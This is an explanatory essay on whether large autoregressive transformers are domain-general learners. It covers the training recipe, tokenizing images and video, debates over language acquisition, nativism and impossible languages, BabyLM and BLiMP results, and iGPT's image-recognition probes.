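# Are large autoregressive transformers domain-general learners, and what would that show?

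## What would make a large autoregressive transformer a domain-general learner?

An autoregressive transformer is a neural network that predicts each element of a sequence from the elements before it. The best-known examples are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Given the opening of a sentence, a language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Developers have since trained the same type of network, in much the same way, on other modalities, or kinds of data, including images, video, sound and recorded actions.

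That record suggests that the transformer may be a domain-general learner, meaning one that acquires skills in many unlike domains by the same mechanism, without parts built for each domain. OpenAI had already called transformers "domain agnostic" in 2020, when it presented its image model iGPT. Whether the label fits depends on how much the text, image and video cases share, and on what "general" means.

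### The training recipe

From here on, "recipe" means an architecture, a training objective and an optimiser, without the data. The architecture is the layout of the network, and the objective is the quantity that training reduces. The optimiser is the rule for changing the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes.

The network processes a sequence of tokens, such as pieces of words, pixels, or codes for patches of an image. Each token is an entry in a fixed, numbered vocabulary, so the network receives the word "cat" only as a number. It converts each token into a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, adds information about the token's position, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward step, which processes each position on its own.

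Millière (2025), in *Transformers*, explains attention in terms of queries, keys and values. For each token the layer computes three vectors with those names. It compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the value vectors in those proportions. In symbols, the weight that position i gives to position j is

exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √d)

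where d is the length of the query and key vectors. An autoregressive transformer restricts j and l to positions up to i, which keeps the answer out of the input. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", for instance, the network needs information from "keys", three words back, and a large weight on that position supplies it. Nothing in the formula refers to words, or to neighbours on a page or a screen.

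The training objective comes from the chain rule of probability, which splits the probability of a whole sequence into a product of next-element probabilities:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The chain rule is an identity that holds for any probability distribution over sequences, so a perfect next-element predictor would be a perfect model of the whole sequence, whether the elements are letters or pixels. *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) writes out the same product for the pixels of an image, taken row by row. The chain rule therefore guarantees that the objective applies to any such sequence, but whether a network of practical size can learn the individual factors is an empirical question.

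Training measures the network's errors with the cross-entropy loss, the average over the sequence of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where p is now the network's estimate. A position adds 0.69 to the sum (using natural logarithms) if the network gave probability 0.5 to the token that came next, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The loss usually cannot reach zero. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the sum of the entropy of the data, which no predictor can remove, and a measure of the gap between the network's distribution and the true one. For a record of fair coin tosses, the best possible loss is 0.69 per toss.

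Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then adjusts the weights in small steps. One step draws a random batch of examples, computes the loss on it, works out for every weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly (the gradient), and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size. Yan and colleagues use batches of 512 images, so at 32×32 pixels each step uses 524,288 next-pixel predictions. They train with Adam, a common variant of SGD that adapts the step for each weight using running averages of past gradients. From here on, "SGD" includes such variants.

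Training on a large, broad collection of data in this way is called pretraining. Developers of current language models add further stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented family of models, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), an analysis of the energy used to develop that family, describe two shorter stages of the same kind, followed by supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as applying the same next-token loss to pairs of prompts and good responses. Preference optimisation uses pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a fixed rule checks them (whether a sum is right, for example), and the trainer adjusts the weights to make successful answers more probable. The sequence can vary. In one line of Olmo 3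 models that *Represented but misread* (2026) examines, reinforcement learning starts directly from the pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning in between.

Reinforcement learning departs from the recipe defined above. The network still produces its output token by token, but it is now trained to improve the score of a whole answer rather than to predict the next token in recorded data. A finished chatbot's skill at mathematics is therefore weak evidence about what next-token prediction can teach on its own. Assessing that requires results from pretrained models that have not gone through the later stages of training.

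### Turning images, video and sound into sequences

Unlike text, an image does not arrive as a sequence, so someone has to decide what its elements are and in which order to read them. The simplest choice is to give every stored value its own token. OpenAI reduced the colours in iGPT's images to a palette of 512, which yields one token per pixel, or 1,024 tokens for a 32×32 image. Henighan and colleagues used separate red, green and blue values, which yield 3,072 tokens for an image of that size. *MEGABYTE* (Yu, Simig and colleagues, 2023) works with raw bytes throughout, so a 256×256 colour image becomes 196,608 tokens, and one second of sound at 16,000 two-byte samples becomes 32,000.

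Most developers shorten the sequence with a learned tokenizer. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe a typical one for their image generator LlamaGen in *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion*. An encoder network shrinks a 256×256 image to a 16×16 grid of vectors. The tokenizer replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook of 16,384 learned vectors, and the transformer receives only the 256 entry numbers. To produce an image, the transformer generates 256 new numbers, and a decoder network turns them into pixels. Henighan and colleagues similarly encoded video frames of only 64×64 pixels as 256 tokens each, so sixteen frames made a sequence of 4,096 tokens.

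| Data | Encoding | Tokens | Tokens squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256×256 colour image | Learned tokenizer | 256 | 65,536 |
| 32×32 image | One token per pixel | 1,024 | 1.0 million |
| 32×32 colour image | Three tokens per pixel | 3,072 | 9.4 million |
| 16 video frames | Learned tokenizer, 256 tokens per frame | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| One second of sound | Raw bytes | 32,000 | 1.0 billion |
| 256×256 colour image | Raw bytes | 196,608 | 38.7 billion |

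The last column matters because attention compares every position with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence length. Doubling both sides of an image quadruples the number of pixels and multiplies the comparisons by sixteen. LlamaGen's tokenizer makes the sequence 768 times shorter than raw bytes would, which cuts the comparisons by a factor of about 590,000.

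The quadratic part of attention adds little computation for ordinary text. Yu and colleagues point out that it took only 1.4% of the computation in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, while the feed-forward layers, whose computation grows in proportion to length, took nearly all the rest. But GPT-3 handled 2,048 tokens at a time. A raw 256×256 colour image is 96 times longer, and at that length, by the same arithmetic, the quadratic part would take more than half of the total.

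Some ways around the problem don't need a learned tokenizer. Yu and colleagues cut the bytes into fixed-size patches, then run a large transformer over the patches and a small one over the bytes inside each patch. With the best patch size, the computation needed for attention grows as the sequence length to the power 4/3 instead of 2. *Bytes Are All You Need* (2023) trains transformers to classify files from sequences of up to 150,528 raw bytes, using a convolution (a small filter that slides along the sequence) to shorten the input before attention. Both methods depart from the plain transformer because of the length of the data.

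A learned tokenizer has a different drawback. It discards information, and no transformer can learn the detail it removes. With 16,384 possible codes, a token carries at most 14 bits, so 256 tokens hold at most 448 bytes, compared with 196,608 in the original image. Sun and colleagues judge that 256 tokens are too few for good reconstruction. When they encoded images at 384×384 pixels, which takes 576 tokens, a standard measure of the distance between reconstructed and original images fell from 2.19 to 0.94.

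### What stays specific to a domain

The tokenizer is the largest part that developers still build for each kind of data. Yu and colleagues note that even for text, the most widely used tokenizers need rules specific to language. Image tokenizers are more specialized. The encoder and decoder in LlamaGen's tokenizer are convolutional networks, which Millière describes as assuming that important features of pictures lie in small neighbourhoods and that a feature is the same wherever it appears. The tokenizer's training also uses a loss tuned to perceptual similarity between images and a second network that learns to tell reconstructions from real pictures. Sun and colleagues present their result as proof that autoregressive models succeed "without inductive biases on visual signals". An inductive bias is a learner's preference for some of the functions that fit its data over others. The claim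 is roughly right for the transformer but wrong for the whole system, because the tokenizer is itself a substantial vision model, with 72 million weights compared with 111 million in the smallest of the transformers that generate the images.

Knowledge of the domain also enters through position encoding, the part of the network that represents where each token stands. Text needs one coordinate. LlamaGen uses two, for row and column, and the video model in *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (2025) uses three, with patches that span 16×16 pixels and two frames. Henighan and colleagues let some attention layers skip through the sequence with a stride equal to the width of the image. They did this to save computation, but it in effect gives the network information about where each row begins. None of this seems indispensable, since Yan and colleagues trained on pixels with the one-dimensional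 encoding usual for text.

Data selection and augmentation also build in assumptions. Yan and colleagues crop their training images at random and mirror half of them. Mirroring assumes that a cat facing left is as plausible as a cat facing right, but mirroring a sentence would ruin it. The text-to-image version of LlamaGen trained first on 50 million captioned web images and then on 10 million that the developers chose for their visual appeal. Developers select data for language models too. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports that the Olmo 3 developers removed reinforcement learning prompts that the model already answered too reliably to learn from.

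The best settings also differ by modality. Henighan and colleagues found that networks for images, video and mathematics did best with a width about ten times the number of layers, compared with about a hundred times for language. Yu and colleagues tuned their patch size separately for each modality. The right amount of training data varies too. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, raw pixels at 32×32 needed over 400 training tokens per weight, while the usual figure for text is about 20. *VideoFlexTok* (2026) assumed the text figure for its video tokens and trained an extra model on four times as much data in case that assumption was wrong.

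How much these exceptions matter depends on how strictly one reads "without parts built for each". A convolutional tokenizer is clearly such a part, while a change of width or step size is only a minor adjustment. On a strict reading, the good evidence comes from models that work on raw pixels or bytes, which are small or low in resolution because raw data takes so much compute to process. The impressive image and video generators support the weaker claim that one kind of transformer can do the predicting once a specialised module has prepared the data.

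### Four senses of "general learner"

Suppose the system had no special parts at all. It would still be unclear what calling it general amounts to. Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, distinguish several meanings and argue that language models qualify under none of them. They write about learning language, since their interest is in what such models can teach us about children, but the distinctions carry over to other data. A general learner might be:

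- unbiased, with no prior leaning towards some languages over others;
- able to acquire any language, given enough training;
- off-the-shelf, a learner that one could pick without much thought because nobody has fitted it to the task;
- non-modular, learning language by the same means as everything else.

No learner can be unbiased, because training examples never determine what lies beyond them. After 2, 4, 8, the next number may be 16 (doubling) or 14 (adding 2, then 4, then 6), and both fit the data equally well. Without a preference, a learner could only repeat its examples. Chemla and Nefdt add that starting with equal belief in every possibility is itself a choice of starting point. The no-free-lunch theorem, discussed later, is a mathematical form of this point. Millière calls transformers' inductive biases relatively weak but not absent: attention favours relations that depend on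 what the elements are over relations that depend only on their order. The useful question is which biases a transformer has, and why they should suit both text and images.

The seemingly more modest requirement that a learner be able to acquire any language also cannot be met if taken literally. Chemla and Nefdt cite E. Mark Gold, who in 1967 studied a learner that receives correct sentences one at a time and proposes a grammar after each. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, its proposal is correct and no longer changes. Gold showed that this is possible for some families of languages but not for others. It is impossible, for example, for a family made up of every finite language and one infinite language that contains them all. Any sentences received so far fit both a finite language and the infinite one. A learner that settles on the infinite language will be wrong if the true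 language is finite, and a learner that never settles on it will fail if the true language is the infinite one. Chemla and Nefdt stress that the positive results are conditional on potentially endless training, approximate success and a restricted set of languages.

Experiments can test only a limited version of domain-generality. Researchers can train a model on each of several very different data sources, using the same recipe, and measure how far the loss falls and how much data that takes. The amount of data matters because a learner might manage every source and still need a hundred times more examples for some than for others.

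The objection to "off-the-shelf" is the most original part of Chemla and Nefdt's paper. They point out that two optimisation processes produce a modern language model, gradient descent and selection by people. Laboratories compare architectures on benchmarks and build the next generation on the best ones. Chemla and Nefdt put the number of models tested in the millions. This is a rough estimate, made by multiplying round guesses about laboratories, models and decades, but the argument holds as long as the number is large. The surviving models are fitted to language much as a species is fitted to its habitat. When one of them learns English, we cannot conclude that an arbitrary learner would have done so, or that English is easy to learn without suitable biases.

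This argument is hard to answer for language but weaker for other domains. The transformer came out of research on machine translation in 2017, and researchers first selected it for its performance on text. If an architecture chosen for text then learns pixels with few changes, selection for text does not explain the success, at least not directly. Yan and colleagues come close to that case by using a standard language-model architecture on images unrolled into a sequence. The inference holds only as long as nobody has also selected architectures for their performance on images, and by now many groups have. The strongest evidence would therefore come from kinds of data that played no part in choosing the architecture.

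Whether a network is "non-modular" depends on what happens inside it. Chemla and Nefdt imagine joining two networks, each the best at a different task, into a larger network with a switch that sends each input to the one suited to it. From outside, this would look like a single model with two skills, even though the two parts share nothing. Large models have room for such an arrangement, so good performance in two domains does not show that the same processes serve both. Chemla and Nefdt conclude that little can currently be said about whether networks, or brains, are modular.

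That conclusion seems too pessimistic for networks. An experimenter can disable parts of a network and see which skills suffer, or check whether training on one domain speeds up learning in another, and neither is easy to do with a brain. The thought experiment also conflates how a system learns with the result of that learning. An undivided network trained with one loss and one optimiser might still develop separate compartments for text and images. It would have learned both domains in the same way, even though the result was modular. The definition of a domain-general learner given at the start concerns how the system learns, so it rules out parts that engineers build for a domain but allows parts that form during training.

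Of the four senses of "domain-general", "unbiased" needs no experiment, because no learner is unbiased. The other three can each be partly tested with a different kind of evidence: training runs on dissimilar kinds of data, transfer to data that did not influence the architecture's design, and examination of the internals of networks that handle several domains.

### Three claims that often run together

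People who call transformers general may mean that the recipe is general, that one trained network is general, or that such a network is a general agent. Different evidence bears on each claim, and none of the claims implies the others.

The claim about the recipe concerns learning capacity, which is what the recipe can be made to do with suitable data and compute. Separate networks for separate domains are enough to support the claim. Henighan and colleagues, for example, trained models for images, video and mathematics that were "essentially identical, differing only in context length", each on its own kind of data. The recipe's failure in a domain where data and compute are plentiful and a specialised method succeeds would count against the claim.

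The claim about a single network concerns learned content, meaning the knowledge and skills that a particular trained model has. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and iGPT share an architecture, but GPT-2 cannot complete a photograph and iGPT cannot use English, because neither was trained on the other's data. A model can learn something new from examples in its input without changing its weights (in-context learning), but how well it does this also depends on what it has already learned. Supporting the claim therefore requires testing the same weights in several domains. *Emu3* (2024) offers a candidate, a transformer trained on text, images and video by next-token prediction alone. Its successor, described in *Emu3.5* (2025), was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, mostly frames and transcripts from internet videos. A network that handles text and video may still be unable to model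 protein sequences, even though a network with the same architecture and training method might learn to do so perfectly well if trained on them.

The claim about agency requires different evidence. General agency means pursuing goals over long periods in unfamiliar settings, choosing actions and correcting course with little help. The cross-entropy loss measures none of this. It scores each prediction against a recorded sequence, which continues the same way whatever the network predicted. An agent's actions change what happens next, so a mistake can alter every situation that follows. Success as an agent also doesn't show that the recipe alone produced it, because a working agent usually also depends on reinforcement learning and on software that supplies the model's tools and stores its notes.

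## Does it learn language without being built for language?

Linguists have argued since the 1960s over whether a general learner could acquire a human language. Nativists, most famously Noam Chomsky, hold that children need innate knowledge specific to language. Empiricists think general learning abilities, applied to what children hear and see, are enough. Language models bear on the dispute because they produce grammatical text even though nobody writes a grammar into them.

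The main nativist argument, the "poverty of the stimulus", is that the sentences a child hears fit infinitely many grammars, yet children settle on the same complex rules. Yes/no questions are the usual example. To turn "The dog is hungry" into "Is the dog hungry?", a child could move the first auxiliary verb to the front (a linear rule) or move the auxiliary of the main clause (a hierarchical rule). The two rules give different results only in longer sentences. The hierarchical rule turns "The dog that is barking is hungry" into "Is the dog that is barking hungry?", while the linear rule produces "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Nativists say that children rarely hear sentences that would show which rule is right, yet still choose the hierarchical one. Chomsky's explanation is a universal grammar, a set of innate constraints on the grammars a child considers.

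### What a model's success could prove

If a network with no built-in grammar learns the hierarchical rule from text, the text must contain enough information for at least one such learner. Gabe Dupre calls this a possibility proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and (Large) Language Models*. It shows that the rule can be learned from data, but not that children learn it that way.

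The cleanest test is an ablation experiment. Nativists argue that children master some constructions without hearing the sentences they would need to learn them from experience alone. Researchers remove those kinds of sentences from the training text, train a model on the rest, and check whether it still masters the construction.

Even a positive result counts against nativism only if three further conditions hold. The model must not make up for the missing sentences with some other advantage, such as far more text. Its design must not contain a hidden bias towards language, which is hard to guarantee because researchers selected the architecture for its performance on text. And the model must acquire the knowledge that speakers have, rather than some other way of producing the same sentences, because nativist arguments concern what people know about their language.

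A domain-general learner need not learn as children do, so it does not have to meet all these conditions. The comparison with children is still useful for measuring how much data the recipe needs and for finding hard tests.

### Testing grammar with minimal pairs

Researchers usually test a model's grammar by comparing the probabilities it assigns to two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, known as a minimal pair. They compare two sentences because the probability of one reveals little about whether it is grammatical. Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", for example, is grammatical but very improbable. Asking a chatbot whether a sentence is grammatical tests its ability to talk about grammar, which many competent speakers lack.

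Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, give the pair "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". The model's probability for each sentence is the product of its next-token probabilities. With made-up figures, the calculation looks like this:

| Next word | "Mary likes her bike" | "Mary like her bike" |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
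| likes / like | 0.004 | 0.0001 |
| her | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| bike | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Whole sentence | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6 × 10⁻¹³ |

The model gives the grammatical sentence about 67 times the probability of the ungrammatical one, so it passes this pair, and it would also pass if the margin were 1%. A model's score is the share of pairs in which the grammatical sentence has the higher probability, and guessing would give 0.5.

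The most widely used collection, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs covering twelve areas of English grammar. Individual people agree with its answers roughly 90% of the time, and their pooled judgments agree 96% of the time. Some linguists object that people can judge a sentence on its own, while the test only requires models to compare it with an ungrammatical version. If they are right, the test is easier than what speakers can do, and a low score is more informative than a high one.

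Models trained on plenty of text do well on common constructions. Dupre cites a 2019 study of BERT, a transformer that Google trained to fill in masked words rather than predict the next one. BERT was nearly perfect at matching verbs to subjects, even with distracting nouns between them, as in "The keys to the cabinet are".

### Questions with gaps

Wh-questions are harder. In "Which article did you file?", listeners interpret "which article" as the object of "file", although it comes at the front. Linguists say that the phrase has moved and left a gap after the verb. A model that has learned wh-movement should predict a gap later in the sentence after a question phrase, and no gap otherwise. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, cite experiments on such gaps going back to 2018. They conclude from this and other work that language models represent hierarchical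 structure, though not always as people do.

Two rarer constructions test whether a network has learned the general rule or only its most frequent cases. "Which article did you file without reading?" has one gap after "file" and another after "reading". Linguists call the second gap parasitic because it is acceptable only when the first is present, so "Which article did you file the report without reading?" is ungrammatical. In across-the-board movement, a phrase must leave a gap in both halves of a coordination. "Which article did you file and read?" is grammatical, but "Which article did you file and read the report?" is not.

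Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir tested two small networks on thousands of such pairs, and Bazin and colleagues report the results. Both networks had learned from about 10 million words of transcribed conversation with children. The last row below comes from an earlier study of the same networks and gives the share of yes/no questions in which they favoured the hierarchical rule.

| Test | Transformer | Recurrent network |
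|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Across-the-board movement | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Hierarchical rule in yes/no questions | 0.26 | 0.15 |

Bazin and colleagues say that the networks hardly beat chance on the two kinds of gap. The transformer's score of 0.69 is slightly better than that suggests, but a network with a general rule for wh-movement would not fall to 0.31 on the related construction. A score below 0.5 means that the transformer usually gave the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability, perhaps because "file the report" is a more familiar sequence than "file without".

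These failures occurred in small networks trained on little text, so we can't infer from them what larger networks learn. The training objective may also matter. Futrell and Mahowald cite two studies of question formation in which networks trained on the same data learned the linear rule under one objective and the hierarchical rule under another.

### Learning from as much text as a child

Dupre cites an estimate that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, or 10 to 35 million by their fifth birthday. Bazin and colleagues use a figure of about 50 million by that age, when several studies find that children's grammar is already close to an adult's. Qwen2.5, a family of language models from 2024, was trained on 18 trillion tokens. A child who heard 7 million words a year would need over two and a half million years to hear that many. Tokens are often shorter than words, but accounting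 for this barely reduces the difference.

Children have their own advantages, because they see what people are talking about and people answer them. Researchers have trained a network to match words to objects using video from a camera that a child wore, but most work on closing the gap concerns text.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, asks entrants to train the best model they can on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The organisers' English corpus mixes transcribed speech, some of it addressed to children, with books, subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles, and entrants may substitute their own text. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out that the rules don't limit computation, only words and, in recent editions, the number of passes through the data. Bazin and colleagues collected BLiMP scores for leading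 entries up to the 2025 edition:

| Model | Trained to predict | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT (2023) | Masked words | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| GPT-BERT (2024) | Masked and next words | 0.71 or 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AMLM (2025) | Masked words | 0.71 | – |
| Simple Diffusion (2025) | Masked words | – | 0.77 |
| GPT-2 (2025 baseline) | Next word | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Bazin and colleagues give one figure for GPT-BERT at 10 million words in their text and another in their table. They also warn that evaluation methods vary between studies, so the apparent decline since 2023 may not be real.

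No model reaches the human level of about 0.9. The best ones are not autoregressive transformers in the sense used here, because they learn partly or wholly by filling in masked words using the context on both sides. The plain next-word predictor scores 0.09 higher when trained on ten times as much text. If that rate held, it would need around 5 billion words to reach 0.9, but Bazin and colleagues find that the gains shrink as the corpus grows.

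The comparison with children also favors the models more than it appears to. Ten passes through 100 million words amount to a billion words of exposure, about twenty times what Bazin and colleagues estimate for a five-year-old.

Scores are lower still on PoSH-Bench, a 2026 set of 4,500 pairs that targets the constructions in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments. GPT-2 models scored 0.65 after training on 10 million words of a child-oriented corpus and 0.69 after 50 million. They stayed near chance on question formation whatever the corpus.

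Child-like input makes less difference than one might expect. GPT-2 models scored 0.61 on BLiMP whether they trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children or the same amount of Wikipedia text. Bazin and colleagues take such results as a sign that children and language models compute differently. The evidence for that is mixed, since models trained on 10 million words scored 0.65 on PoSH-Bench with the child-oriented corpus and 0.49 with Wikipedia.

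Their claim that BabyLM has neither refuted the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument nor shown that an innate grammar is necessary is better supported. Nearly all the results so far are also about English. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the 2026 edition, which adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

### Impossible languages

Another nativist objection is that language models learn too much. Linguists call a language impossible if people could in principle communicate in it but children could not acquire it naturally. One candidate is a version of English in which the ending that marks a verb as singular or plural appears four words after the verb. The rule is simple, but it depends on counting words, and no known language has rules like that.

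The argument is that a theory of human language has to explain why people can acquire only some of the languages one could invent. A learner that acquires impossible languages as easily as real ones does not have the same limits, so it is too general to explain human language, however good its English. Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull claimed in the *New York Times* in 2023 that ChatGPT and similar programs learn both kinds "with equal facility".

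The first premise is less certain than it sounds. Kallini and Potts (2025) note in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* that raising children on an impossible language would be deeply unethical, so nobody has direct evidence that they would fail to learn it. Futrell and Mahowald mention a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. Nativists cite it for a different finding, that the brain handles real and impossible rules in different regions.

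The second premise is easier to test. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Futrell, Mahowald, Potts and Isabel Papadimitriou trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on English and on systematically altered versions of it. Some versions reversed or shuffled the words, and others moved verb markers by a fixed number of positions. During training, perplexity on unseen text stayed lower for English than for the altered versions. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so a perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

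The chain rule can factor a sentence's probability in any order, so a perfect predictor would have the same loss on a sentence before and after a reversible alteration. A difference in perplexity between the two must then come from the learner's biases or from insufficient training. Random shuffling, however, adds uncertainty that no learner can remove, since ten different words have over 3.6 million possible orders.

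Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, are therefore right to discount the random shuffle, which was the hardest version. They also discount a fixed shuffle that uses a different word order for each sentence length, since the model in effect has to learn a separate language for every length. They say the remaining versions were almost as easy as English. Futrell and Mahowald reply that every altered version was harder than English.

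Both descriptions can be true. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, ran similar comparisons with GPT-2. Full reversal raised perplexity by 1.1%, moving a marker four tokens along raised it by 8.1%, and the fixed shuffle raised it by 58.3%.

Results from other languages weaken the case for a human-like preference. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six altered versions of each. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, which is no better than chance. Russian and Italian were harder than every altered version of the other seven languages. *Anything Goes?* (2025) likewise found that learning difficulty mostly separates a real language from its own impossible versions, but doesn't separate real from impossible languages when they are compared across languages.

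Counting only the direction of each difference gives small differences the same weight as large ones, and one of the alterations only swaps the first and third tokens of a sentence. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a strong preference for human languages. Only one alteration, swapping neighbouring tokens, made almost every language (eight out of nine) harder for GPT-2.

The measurements also depend heavily on the set-up. Ziv and colleagues found that reversed English was slightly easier to learn than English. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), a small GPT-2 finished with a loss of 1.81 on reversed text and 0.83 on natural text. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) describes a study in which altered languages reached similar perplexity but took longer to learn. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that their tokenizer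 and training schedule differ from those of the 2024 study. They argue that a sound measure of learnability shouldn't be so sensitive to such differences, but that criticism also applies to their own results.

The effect of scale is also unclear. Jia and colleagues found that the perplexity gap for the fixed shuffle fell from 58.3% in GPT-2 to 17.0% in a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights. They conclude that scale makes impossible languages learnable. But the Qwen models had already been trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary language, and the researchers only fine-tuned them on the altered text. The models may have learned to decode scrambled English, which is easier than learning a scrambled language from scratch.

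The size of the effect also depends on the measure. Relative to the loss on normal text, the fixed shuffle raised the loss by about 15% for GPT-2 and about 17% for the Qwen model, so the gap did not shrink by that measure. It did shrink for verb markers moved by four words, from 9% to about 1%.

Researchers can also try to build in the missing preference. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving a network a structural bias before it trains on natural text favours natural languages over impossible ones. Such a bias might make transformers better models of how children learn language, but less general.

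Dupre points out that empiricists are in an awkward position because a language model must lack innate biases specific to language to count against nativism, but must find human languages easier to learn than others to resemble human learners. It can do both only if it has a general bias that happens to suit language. The leading candidate is information locality, a preference for data in which elements that help to predict each other are close together. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* notes that the altered languages that are hardest to learn are those that disrupt local statistics, and Futrell and Mahowald argue that a preference for locality would help with many other tasks.

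Current evidence suggests that small transformers have a mild bias of this kind but few of the firm limits that nativists attribute to children. This counts against treating them as a theory of human language, though it fits the view that they are domain-general learners.

### A model of people or a model of text?

In *What do Language Models Model?*, Klein (2025) argues from the architecture of language models that they capture the text they are trained on, not the human capacities that produced it. He archived the paper as an unfinished draft but stands by its general argument.

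Klein starts from the claim, well supported in cognitive science, that people process language using structures richer than an ordered list, such as trees of phrases within phrases. He then points out that information in an autoregressive transformer passes only forwards, so adding words to the end of a text leaves the vectors at earlier positions essentially unchanged.

Klein's example is the pair "To fish, you need a rod" and "To fish, you are a giant". "Fish" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second, but you can only tell which from the words that follow. A system that builds a tree would have to attach those later words to the earlier structure. A transformer cannot go back and change the vector at "fish", so he concludes that it probably works with a list at most.

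His alternative draws on automata, simple machines that change state as they read each symbol. 2022 work by Liu and colleagues indicates that transformers can often compute the whole series of states in a few parallel steps. For example, suppose a machine enters state A whenever it reads 0 and state B whenever it reads 1. One can find all its states without running it by replacing every 0 with A and every 1 with B at once. Klein suggests that language models do something similar for a much larger automaton that could have produced the corpus. That automaton need not resemble anything in a speaker's head.

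The weak point is the step from "cannot revise earlier positions" to "cannot represent a tree". Klein concedes that a transformer could represent a tree if later positions carried information about the whole structure so far, but he sees no obvious mechanism for this. Attention looks like one. At "rod", the network can draw on the vectors of all the preceding words and store a new analysis there without changing the old vector at "fish", much as a listener can reinterpret a sentence without changing what she heard.

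Whether trained networks do this is an empirical question. Futrell and Mahowald, who are not answering Klein, reject the general inference that a system trained on strings can only represent strings, since people learn language from sound and represent much more than sound. They cite experiments in which researchers find a pattern inside a network that seems to encode a grammatical property, alter the pattern, and check whether the output changes accordingly. Such experiments make "a list at most" look too strong, though a network could represent hierarchy differently from a person.

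Dupre gives a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on the architecture. Text reflects speakers' beliefs, intentions and habits as well as their grammar, and the most compact model of that mixture need not contain the grammar as a separate part. Klein's conclusion could therefore be right even if his argument from the architecture fails. It still wouldn't count against the transformer's generality, which Klein attributes to the lack of built-in structured formats. Without them, the network has to learn the structure of each domain from the data.

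## Does the same recipe learn images and video?

Images are a harder test of generality than text, because researchers selected the transformer for its performance on language. A pixel also carries less meaning than a word. Yan and colleagues point out that "cat" stands for an animal with fur and whiskers, while a single pixel value could come from a cat, a car or the sky. Turning an image into a sequence removes its two-dimensional layout. In a 32×32 image read row by row, each pixel comes 32 places after the one directly above it. A network that uses the usual position encoding for text has to learn from the data that the two are neighbours.

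A network could count as having learned images if it predicts new ones well, generates convincing ones, or computes internal vectors that reveal what an image shows. Researchers have most often tested the vectors, because this gives a single accuracy figure that they can compare across very different models.

### Recognising objects after predicting pixels

OpenAI built iGPT in 2020 by training the GPT-2 architecture on pixels, and deliberately left out convolutions and two-dimensional position encodings. It trained three models, with 76 million to 1.4 billion weights, on ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs that people have sorted into 1,000 categories. It trained a fourth, with 6.8 billion weights, on ImageNet and images from the web. It did not use the category labels to train any of them.

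OpenAI used a linear probe to find out what the networks had learned. The experimenter passes labelled images through the trained network, records the vectors at one layer, averages them over all positions, and fits a classifier that can only weight and add up the resulting numbers. The network's weights stay fixed, so researchers call these numbers frozen features. If such a simple classifier can tell a heron from a flamingo, the network must already have done most of the processing needed to distinguish them.

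On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the 1.4-billion-weight model reached 96.3% accuracy. SimCLR, a convolutional network that learns by giving similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture, reached 95.3%, and a convolutional network trained on ImageNet's labels reached 94.0%. On ImageNet itself, the largest iGPT model reached 72.0%, below SimCLR's 76.5%.

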